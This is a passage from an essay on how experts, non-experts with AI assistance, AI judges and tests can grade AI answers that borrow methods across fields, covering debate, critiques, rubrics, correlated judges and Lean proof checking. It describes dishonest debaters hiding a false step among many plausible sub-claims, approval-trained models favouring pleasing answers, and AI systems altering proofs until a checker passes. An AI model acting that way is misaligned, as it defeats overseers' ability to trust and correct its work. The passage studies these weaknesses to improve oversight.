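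where the sum runs over k = 3, 4 and 5, and C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of five. The panel catches the error 2.7% of the time, which is much worse than one expert working alone. Majority voting helps when each voter is more likely than not to be right, and here each voter will probably miss the error.

Now suppose that any one objection counts. The panel misses the error only if all five experts do, so it catches the error with probability 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. Changing the voting rule makes the same panel twenty times as likely to catch the error.

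The second rule rejects some sound answers, because experts also object to things that are fine. If each of five experts has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound answer, the panel will reject 41% of sound answers under this rule, compared with less than 1% under majority voting. An objection should probably lead to a closer look before any rejection.

Dividing the work can do better still. Suppose an epidemiologist lists the conditions behind the formula, with a 0.8 probability of including the false one. A banking expert then checks each condition on the list, with a 0.8 probability of recognising the false one. Together they catch the error 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. These two people do better than five people with the right to object, because each has a question they are equipped to answer. This advantage depends on the invented 0.8, and if both probabilities were below about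 0.75, the five would do better.

So far we have assumed that the experts miss errors independently, which is optimistic because people with similar training tend to overlook similar things. Suppose instead that half of all false conditions are invisible to everyone on the panel, and that each expert has a 0.3 probability of noticing each of the rest. Each expert still notices 15% of all false conditions on average.

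| Procedure | Independent experts | Half of errors invisible to all | Experts notice or miss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Majority of five | 2.7% | 8.2% | 15% |
| Any objection among five | 56% | 42% | 15% |
| Any objection among ten | 80% | 49% | 15% |

When experts share blind spots, enlarging the panel soon stops being worth the money. Ten experts catch 49% of errors, and no number of similar experts could catch more than half. If the experts always notice or miss the same errors, a panel of any size catches only what one expert would. Majority voting improves as the experts become more alike, but only because it starts out worse than a single expert.

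The divided procedure can also fail when epidemiologists take a condition for granted. The probability that one of them lists it might then be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and detection would drop to 8%. Asking a second epidemiologist would hardly help. The banking expert knows the relevant fact but wouldn't be asked about it unless an epidemiologist listed the condition.

### Writing the transfer down

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate version of listing and checking in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*. Their system, BLAZE, organises research that people and AI agents carry out together. They treat each transfer between fields as a claim that could be shown to be false, because similar terms in two fields can conceal different concepts, measurements or causal assumptions. They record each transfer in a "Transfer Object"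 with five entries. For the answer about banks, the entries might read as follows.

| Entry | The answer about banks |
|---|---|
| Source-field assumption | An infection passes only from one individual to another |
| Target mapping | Infection is bank failure, contact is a loan, and immunity is extra capital |
| Construct mismatch | An immune person passes nothing on, but a strengthened bank may sell assets and push prices down |
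| Required target-field evidence | How much of the harm between banks travels through prices |
| Rejection test | Reject the formula if failures keep spreading in a realistic model with 67% of banks strengthened |

AI agents help maintain the record, but experts from both fields decide whether the concepts are equivalent and what evidence would be enough. Yao and colleagues don't allow a majority vote or an agent's confidence to settle a substantive disagreement between the fields. The transfer stays provisional until there is an acceptable test or the experts reject the transfer. The arithmetic above supports the ban on voting, since the one person who noticed the problem would usually be outvoted.

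The entry for evidence from the target field is probably the most useful one. Jung and colleagues' instructions for judging an analogy call for an explicit mapping and an attempt to falsify it. But the judge may map only what the texts state or strongly imply, and the attempt at falsification focuses on problems like borrowed terms and surface resemblance. A judge could follow these instructions and still miss an omitted condition. A panel that has to say what evidence it needs from banking is more likely to look outside the answer.

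There is little evidence for any of this yet. Yao and colleagues write that parts of the system are in use, including the specialised agents and the knowledge base, but that reliable transfer between fields in general is still "under validation". Their completed case studies examine questions such as whether results can be traced to their sources and whether failed experiments stay on file, but not how many false transfers the experts catch. The quality of the first entry on the form also still depends on the person who fills it in.

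### When deference leaves the link unchecked

A panel can follow all the customs that Lamont and colleagues describe and still approve the answer about banks. The epidemiologist approves the formula, the banking expert approves the account of loans, and each accepts the other's verdict. Nobody has checked the link between the formula and the loans, yet the approval appears to have the backing of both fields.

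Research on grant panels gives this objection some support. Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, observed panels at a wide variety of funders and found that panelists' individual assessments were partial and tended to favour work like their own. Discussion may have reinforced this. Bammer (2016), in *Is Peer Review an Achilles Heel for Interdisciplinary Work?*, argues that reviewers from single disciplines are poorly equipped to judge how a project combines its parts. Some of what they need to know may not belong to any discipline on the panel. When Bammer studied whether doctors could prescribe heroin to dependent users, the police feared that the scheme would attract users from elsewhere, a "honeypot effect" that none of the disciplines involved had thought of.

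Defenders of panels can answer that an organiser can replace the habit of deference with a procedure. For example, the banking expert could first describe every way in which one bank's trouble can hurt another, and the epidemiologist could then say which of these have a counterpart in an epidemic. The epidemiologist would then only have to recognise that nothing in the formula corresponds to bond prices, instead of having to think of them unprompted. If listing and checking catches 64% of errors, and this exchange catches half of the remainder, the total rises to 82%. These numbers are again invented, and the exchange takes time and some grasp of each other's language, but it deals directly with the conditions that source experts forget to list.

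Some evidence suggests that panels can be less deferential. Laudel's *Conclave in the Tower of Babel* describes a review procedure that gave applicants more power and forced reviewers to learn about each other's fields. This helped with the strain of judging interdisciplinary proposals, but the procedure seemed to suit only areas where such research was common and the fields were not too far apart. A language model's more unusual combinations of fields would often fall outside those limits.

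In *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*, Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues asked members of a Dutch panel to reassess four proposals using explicit criteria, including how well each project integrated its fields. The criteria revealed what different members meant by interdisciplinary research, and the discussion improved. But all four proposals had already won funding, so the exercise couldn't show whether the panel had become better at identifying bad proposals. The paper also cites earlier studies in which outside experts' assessments had little demonstrable effect on panels' decisions. Asking an epidemiologist to assess an answer by email may therefore achieve much less than including one on the panel.

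### What funding rates can and cannot show

If panels handled links between fields badly, their funding decisions might show it. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to a large Australian programme that covers every discipline. They scored each proposal by how evenly it was spread across fields and how distant those fields were, using a method biologists developed to measure biodiversity. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding, even after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

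Bammer sees two possible explanations for the funding rates. Reviewers with no experience of interdisciplinary research may have treated the proposals unfairly, or the proposals may have been worse. The rates fit both explanations, so they can't show whether the panels judged the proposals well.

The Australian Research Council, which runs the programme, responded by letting applicants label their proposals as interdisciplinary and by recruiting more assessors with interdisciplinary expertise. In 2017 the success rate was 18.5% for interdisciplinary proposals and 18.7% for all proposals, according to the council's *Interdisciplinary projects*, a written answer to a senator. The overall rate includes interdisciplinary proposals, which made up 59% of the funded projects, so the figures imply a rate of about 19% for the rest, which is still close. But the figures depend on applicants' own labels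 and cover all of the council's schemes, so they don't show that the earlier penalty disappeared.

COST, a European programme that funds international research networks, doesn't sort proposals into disciplinary panels. Applicants name up to five research areas, and COST uses these to find reviewers with matching expertise. In *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022) analysed 1,928 COST proposals and 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers. They found that interdisciplinarity had a negligible and not statistically significant effect on the evaluations, whatever the reviewers' own disciplines.

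Together, the two studies are weak evidence that the penalty comes from how funders organise the review, rather than simply from interdisciplinary work being harder to like. This would fit the arithmetic, in which the same experts do well or badly depending on the rules. The comparison is loose, however, because the programmes differ in country, in what they fund and in how the researchers measured interdisciplinarity. In *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, Seeber leaves open whether the result would hold for national schemes or for grants to individuals and small teams.

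Neither study can show whether the reviewers were right. If a funder supports 20 of 100 interdisciplinary proposals and 20 of 100 single-field ones, the rates are equal even if it picked the best single-field proposals and the worst interdisciplinary ones. A lower rate for interdisciplinary work could come from prejudice, or from careful experts noticing that the borrowed methods wouldn't work. To calculate how often reviewers approve sound and unsound proposals, someone has to know which proposals were sound, and funders rarely find out how the projects they rejected would have turned out.

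## The view that non-experts can grade with assistance

A panel still needs an expert from each field that an answer draws on, and some researchers hope to avoid that requirement. They think a rater who knows neither epidemiology nor banking could correctly grade the answer about banks if a critic pointed out the flaw, or if an expert had written down beforehand what to look for.

Most of the evidence comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers often study it by "sandwiching". They choose questions that experts can answer and unaided non-experts can't, then give the non-experts help and measure how much closer they get to the experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment from 2022 in which people who simply talked with a language model before answering did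 better than people alone or the model alone.

Non-experts might be able to grade with assistance, because judging an answer can take less knowledge than producing one. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which is pessimistic about novices, says in a footnote that choosing between two experts' answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer. The person choosing can build on whatever the two experts agree about.

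### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who hears two experts contradict each other can have good reason to believe one of them. The novice can check some of the experts' statements, which Goldman called exoteric, but has no way to tell whether many others, the esoteric ones, are true. Goldman therefore listed five sources of indirect evidence about which expert knows more.

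| Source of evidence | Two human experts | An answer from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | One rebuts every objection and the other can't | A model can write a fluent rebuttal to almost anything |
| Agreement from other experts | Others reached the same view independently | Other models may share the mistake |
| Appraisals and credentials | Degrees, or ratings by people who know the field | Benchmark scores, which rarely cover this pair of fields |
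| Interests and biases | One expert has a financial stake | Training on human approval favours answers that please |
| Track record | Past claims that anyone can now check | Often missing for a new combination of fields |

Fluency most weakens the first of these, the evidence a novice gets from watching experts argue. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from seeing one expert answer every objection while the other left objections standing. Goldman considered quick, smooth replies a weaker sign and distrusted them, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A language model replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so a grader can't use smoothness to judge its answers.

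Track records are better evidence. Goldman's example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it would happen, but on the day anyone in the city can look up and see. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right gives a novice reason to trust them. A developer could keep the same kind of record for a model, but banking crises are rare. A model that has been right about banks and epidemics separately may also still be wrong when it combines them.

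*No Trespassing!* objects that using these signs well also takes expertise. For example, agreement among scientists counts for more when they reached their views independently, but scientists in every field depend on one another, and only someone who knows the field can judge how much dependence is healthy. So the signs help people who already trust the right sources extend that trust to new ones, but not people who have no idea whom to believe, such as a grader who knows neither field.

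Assistance could get around this objection by turning claims that only experts can judge into claims that non-experts can check. If a critic says that banks also harm one another by selling bonds, the rater can look that up instead of judging who seems more knowledgeable.

### Written critiques

The simplest form of help is a written critique, in which a model lists what might be wrong with an answer. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and others in 2022, in which raters looked for flaws in summaries focused on a given topic. Raters who also saw critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws than they did unassisted. This gain is relative, so a rater who would have found 4 of 20 flaws alone would find 6 and still miss 14.

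A critique works like the hint in the tumour experiment, which let most people use an analogy they hadn't thought of themselves. Many raters could probably see that falling bond prices matter if someone mentioned them. But the experimenters always gave a good hint, while a critic might give a misleading one, such as that the epidemic formula fails for banks because banks follow regulations and viruses don't. A rater who knows neither field may find this as convincing as the real objection about bond prices.

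Flaws in a summary are also easier to confirm than flaws in an answer that combines two fields. A rater can check whether a summary leaves something out by going back to the text, but has no single text to consult on whether an epidemic formula applies to banks. Recchia and colleagues similarly call the tasks relatively simple compared with problems that require deep expertise.

They also warn that most experiments record whether a judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real flaw. A rater could correctly reject the answer about banks because a critic flagged an R0 of 3 as too high, but would then approve the next answer that used a better estimate of R0 in the same unsuitable formula. To detect such cases, Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and had experts mark the errors.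 On some of these tasks in 2025, experts were still better than the best models at finding errors, so a critic could have missed flaws that an expert would have caught.

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and others, described by Recchia and colleagues, one model learned to write correct solutions and another learned to write wrong but convincing ones, while a weaker model learned to tell them apart. The explanations became easier to check, but accuracy fell modestly. The problems were grade-school mathematics, where the question contains all the information needed to solve it. But an easily checked answer about banks would have to state its assumption of spread by contact, which a model can't do if it hasn't identified that assumption.

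### Debate between models

In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth a debater's best strategy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with people in every role. They used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one tempting wrong answer. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story. The judge hadn't, and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. They did so 74% of the time in a comparison called consultancy,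 where the judge questioned a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half of the time.

In 52% of the errors in consultancy, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence from the judge. An opponent in a debate has a reason to reveal such evidence, but must first notice it. In 46% of the errors in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, because persuasion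 helped the true side of a debate more than the false side.

The judges in both experiments had no access to the text, but they needed no special training to understand quotations from it. In a debate about banks, one side could quote Caccioli on the importance of shared assets, and the judge could confirm that the quotation is genuine. The other side could reply that the R0 of 3 already includes the effect of shared assets, and the first side would have to explain why the formula still fails. The judge would then have to weigh two specialist claims without a quotation that settles which is stronger.

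Consultancy is also a weak baseline. A consultant in these experiments defends the wrong answer half of the time, whereas a model that people consult normally gives the answer it rates best. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used this more natural arrangement, called open consultancy, as its baseline and found that the added assistance gave no overall advantage in two studies with human judges. It also reported no known published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped both people and AI judges more than consultancy did on disputed factual claims, but the objection to consultancy as a baseline still applies.

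The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the grader's position because its judges lacked knowledge but could see all the text. It tested 507 people recruited online on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy showed no real change among participants who instead questioned a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

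| Study | What the judge lacked | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The starting point of 41.3% is low partly because Carro and colleagues deliberately balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Even so, judges were still wrong on more than two in five answers after debate, compared with one in two for guessing. Accuracy rose to 65.3% with voting, when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts and gave confident judges more weight.

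Carro and colleagues asked factual questions, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A participant who learns that supersonic airliners carried passengers can answer several of these questions. The gain could well be smaller for answers that combine two fields, because a grader who learns that banks sell bonds in a crisis, for example, still has to work out how this affects an epidemic formula.

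The benefit of assistance may also shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success in all four games declined as the system grew stronger.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate also depends on the honest debater being able to find the false step. A dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting a false conclusion into many sub-claims that all look plausible. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but not know which sub-claim to attack. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and Recchia and colleagues list it among the pressures that may get worse as questions get harder.

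Suppose an argument depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An opposing debater is right to doubt the conclusion, but any step they challenge will almost certainly turn out to be true. After seeing many challenges fail, a judge will probably side with the dishonest debater.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. In the example, it could give every sub-claim 99% and the conclusion 37%. The prover can then pick a sub-claim and argue that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. An honest estimator can win without finding the hidden flaw, using roughly as much computation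 as its opponent.

The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims barely change the conclusion. The chain of 100 steps isn't stable, because raising each step's chance of being true from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that they all hold from 37% to 90%. The remedy is also a theoretical result, which is little evidence of how a tired rater would behave.

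When an answer borrows a formula, the problem is often a missing condition rather than obfuscation. The answer about banks is short and every step it states is acceptable, so an estimator could correctly rate all of them as likely. Somebody must still judge whether those steps would establish the conclusion, and that judgment depends on the missing condition.

### Rubrics that experts write in advance

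A rubric supplies help before the model has answered. An expert decides what a good answer contains, and a non-expert or an AI judge checks for it. Before comparing such graders, we need a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each mark 70% of criteria as met. If they marked at random at that rate, both would say "met" 49% of the time and "not met" 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of criteria by chance. If they actually agree on 83%, kappa is (0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

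For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in finance and law, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. It must test only one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information a grader needs to apply it. When two experts graded the same answers to 101 tasks, their agreement (kappa) was 0.589. Three AI judges had kappas between 0.535 and 0.605 with the experts, so they agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

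This is good evidence that a rubric lets a grader with less training apply an expert's criteria, but not that the criteria catch every serious mistake. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with the rubric writers about the validity of the criteria 93.9% of the time, but they reviewed them by marking each listed criterion as right or wrong. A reviewer who works this way can easily fail to notice that a criterion is missing.

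In an invented example, a banking expert who expects an ordinary answer about policy writes a rubric for the question about banks. The rubric is used to grade a fuller version of the model's answer that explains how losses pass through loans.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a definite share of banks and shows the calculation | +9 | Yes |
| Explains how a failed bank's lenders lose money | +8 | Yes |
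| States how many further failures each failure causes | +6 | Yes |
| Mentions that forced sales push prices down | +5 | No |
| Confuses a bank's capital with its cash | −7 | No |

The answer earns 23 of 28 points, or 82%. The rubric includes the fact that makes the answer wrong, but leaving it out loses only five points. The rubric's author had no reason to expect an epidemic formula, and so didn't write that leaving out prices would invalidate the 67%.

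Only a grader who knows both fields could apply a general criterion such as "the answer states the conditions for any formula it takes from another field, and those conditions hold here", so it breaks the rule that a criterion must contain everything the grader needs. If the rubric lists the particular conditions instead, a non-expert can apply it, but it covers only the formulas its author thought of.

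Experts can pass on their reasoning as well as their conclusions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts about how they assess AI answers on the news, turned their reasoning into written standards and built an AI judge to apply them. In a preliminary test of spotting bad sources among an answer's citations, the judge agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of 0.79. Two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, wrote their own rubrics without expert guidance and reached 0.30 and 0.03.

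The gap is large, but part of it comes from the definition of a bad source. The experts counted commercial, informal and state-controlled sources as bad, and the unguided agents had to guess this. On the overall quality of an answer's sources, the guided judge agreed with the experts only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.37, against 0.16 and 0.14 for the unguided agents. Forum AI, the company behind the study, also builds judges like the guided one.

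Goldfarb and colleagues say that experts must write standards for each new domain. For answers that combine two fields, that would mean writing standards for every pair of fields. Separate standards for epidemiology and banking wouldn't be enough, because neither set would cover how the two fields affect each other.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge can grade without an expert's rubric. It may be more accurate in both fields than any available rater, and a developer can run several judges for less than the price of one expert. However, an AI judge's grades can depend on different qualities from the ones experts value.

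*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICLR, compared two ways of having a model analyse documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single prompt, and the other used a series of steps, such as identifying hidden assumptions and looking for what was missing. AI judges from three developers preferred the analyses from the longer procedure. Of four experts who didn't know which analysis was which, two preferred the single prompt, one preferred the longer procedure and one saw no meaningful difference.

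AI judges rated the longer procedure furthest ahead of the single prompt on making assumptions explicit. The experts who preferred the single prompt thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. Stating the obvious is a fault in a report for specialists, but it could be a strength in cross-field grading, because the conditions that source experts forget to mention are the ones they find obvious. A banking expert, for example, might learn from a list of assumptions that every epidemiologist takes for granted. The study didn't test this, because its experts read analyses of their own field. An AI judge could also reward an answer for listing ten harmless assumptions without noticing that it omits one that matters.

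Using several AI judges helps less than it seems to. The finding that nine judges are worth about two comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated. The average correlation between two judges was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is then

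k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.391),

which gives 2.18 for nine judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02%. The panel scored 72.0%, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member clearly beat it. Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the three most strongly correlated pairs were all cross-company. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

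Goldman explains why such agreement is such weak evidence. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right. After one approval, the chance that an answer is right is 75%. A second approval from an independent judge with the same rates raises it to 90%. But if the second judge always copies the first, the chance stays at 75%. In general, a second approval raises the chance only if the second judge is more likely to approve what the first approved when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

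In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Kohli's results don't depend on whether Coady or Goldman is right, because Kohli counted the panel's errors directly. But those results come from everyday sentences and from choosing between pairs of responses, so we can't infer from them how strongly AI judges' errors correlate on technical answers. If models have learned from the same literature, and that literature rarely states a condition, their errors on technical answers could be at least as similar as the ones Kohli counted.

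### A condition that nobody foresaw

If no expert wrote the condition into a rubric, an AI judge that only checks the rubric will miss the condition, however closely the judge agrees with experts. A critic or an opposing debater can still raise it, because neither is limited to a list. This is the best argument for assisted grading. A model is trained on text about both epidemics and bond sales, so it has knowledge that a single-field expert lacks.

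But the answer probably came from a model that had read the same things and didn't connect them. Carro and colleagues used copies of one model on both sides of each debate, and a copy may share the blind spot. The copy might do better when its task is to attack an answer, as people often notice mistakes in a rival's work that they would miss in their own. None of the experiments above tested this with a borrowed mechanism. A suitable test would use answers in which each half is correct and only the link between them is wrong, and would ask raters to name the flaw as well as give a verdict.

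A more modest approach is to have a model list every condition it can think of and let a person check them one by one. The divided procedure for panels caught only 8% of errors when the epidemiologist took the condition for granted. If a model listed that condition 60% of the time, and a non-expert who looked it up recognised the problem half the time, the pair would catch 30%. These numbers are invented. A long list also leads to false rejections. If the non-expert wrongly decides that 2% of harmless conditions fail, a list of 50 conditions will lead them to reject 64% of sound answers.

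Developers could also let non-experts grade the answers they feel sure about and send the rest to experts. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. Across their debate and deliberation groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. But an answer reaches an expert only if the rater doubts it. If neither debater mentions bond prices, a rater who has followed every step of the epidemic formula has little reason to doubt the answer.

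## The view that tests should replace judgement

A test can expose an error that nobody suspects. If failures keep spreading through a realistic simulated banking system with 67% of its banks strengthened, the answer about banks is wrong, even if the person counting the failures has never thought about bond prices. On this view, developers should grade an answer by what happens when someone carries it out, and ask for opinions only when nobody can carry it out.

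A developer can run a program, a chemist can do an experiment, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. If a transfer condition fails, the result of a good test changes, even if no one knows about the condition.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

The best evidence for this view comes from two studies that scored the same research ideas before and after people carried them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, for one idea each about new ways of prompting models. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produce ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote every idea in a uniform style so that the writing wouldn't reveal its source. Then 79 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 298 reviews.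 They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and perhaps slightly less feasible.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. Nineteen carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Another 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI. All scores are from 1 to 10.

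| Score | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on every score but finished behind on all of them. The drop in scores was larger for the AI ideas by a statistically significant margin, but the human ideas' final lead was not significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better. Initial and final scores were mostly only weakly related, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting on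 paper tended to end up less exciting than the other AI ideas.

These reviewers were judging work in their own field, so a lack of expertise in the subject can't explain their mistake. Many had assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea's success was "pretty hard to predict", but that it would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers who saw the finished projects also complained about missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. A careful reader could have found some of these faults in the proposal, but the first reviewers almost entirely overlooked them.

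There is little sign that the researchers who carried out the projects spoiled the AI ideas. They made about three changes to each idea, whatever its source, and changed only details of the experiments. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and code quality. In six AI projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the planned human ratings, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

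The findings come from prompting research and a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may differ for newer models or other fields. In the second study, reviewers still used their judgement to give the final scores, but they now had results to assess.

### Predicting an experiment from its description

A grader who approves an untried proposal is predicting that it will work. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how well experts make such predictions, using 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments that researchers published after March 2025. Each question describes what the researchers did and measured, then asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation.

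Experts answered only questions from their own specialities and were right about 20% of the time. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26% without access to the web. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score between 10% and 13%. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

If specialists can seldom predict the results of experiments in their own field, a grader's approval of an untested proposal isn't worth much. But the experts knew which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought only an experiment could give the answer, and about 80% of the time when they thought reasoning was enough. The questions they thought reasoning could answer must have been a minority. If these made up a fifth of the total, overall accuracy would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 ×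 5% = 20%, so a larger share wouldn't fit the result.

Unlike the experts, the models were no more accurate on outcomes they rated as predictable, and were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. But they did better on the questions that the experts rated as predictable. A developer could therefore ask an expert whether reading a proposal is enough to judge it, and pay for a test when it isn't.

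*SciPredict* probably understates how well people can judge answers by reading them, because recognising a good prediction is easier than producing one, and scientists tend to run experiments whose results they can't foresee. On the other hand, the experts stayed within their own specialities. An epidemiologist might well think they can judge the answer about banks by reasoning alone, because the 67% follows from a formula they trust.

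### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the most complete tests. Lean is a computer language for writing theorems and their proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. If the kernel works properly, a proof that passes establishes the theorem exactly as stated in Lean. Fluent writing can't help a faulty proof pass, and the kernel can check millions of lines without becoming less reliable.

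A person still has to decide whether the Lean statement means what readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, since Lean will accept its proof and readers may take it for a proof of the real theorem.

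The code may also cover less than the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a grader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

Comparing the statements can take an expert. When the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the statement alone relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to check that the formal statements are faithful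 to the originals.

A correct theorem can also come with a written proof that nobody has checked. When an AI system translates a proof into Lean, it can alter the argument until the code passes. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean version is enough to show that the theorem is true, provided its statement is right, but anyone grading the written explanation still has to read it.

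### A correct theorem and a practical question

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of AI results on lattice cryptography, with proofs checked in Lean. Lattices are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore based new encryption standards on them, including ML-KEM, which already protects connections in Chrome and Safari, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure to run faster. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

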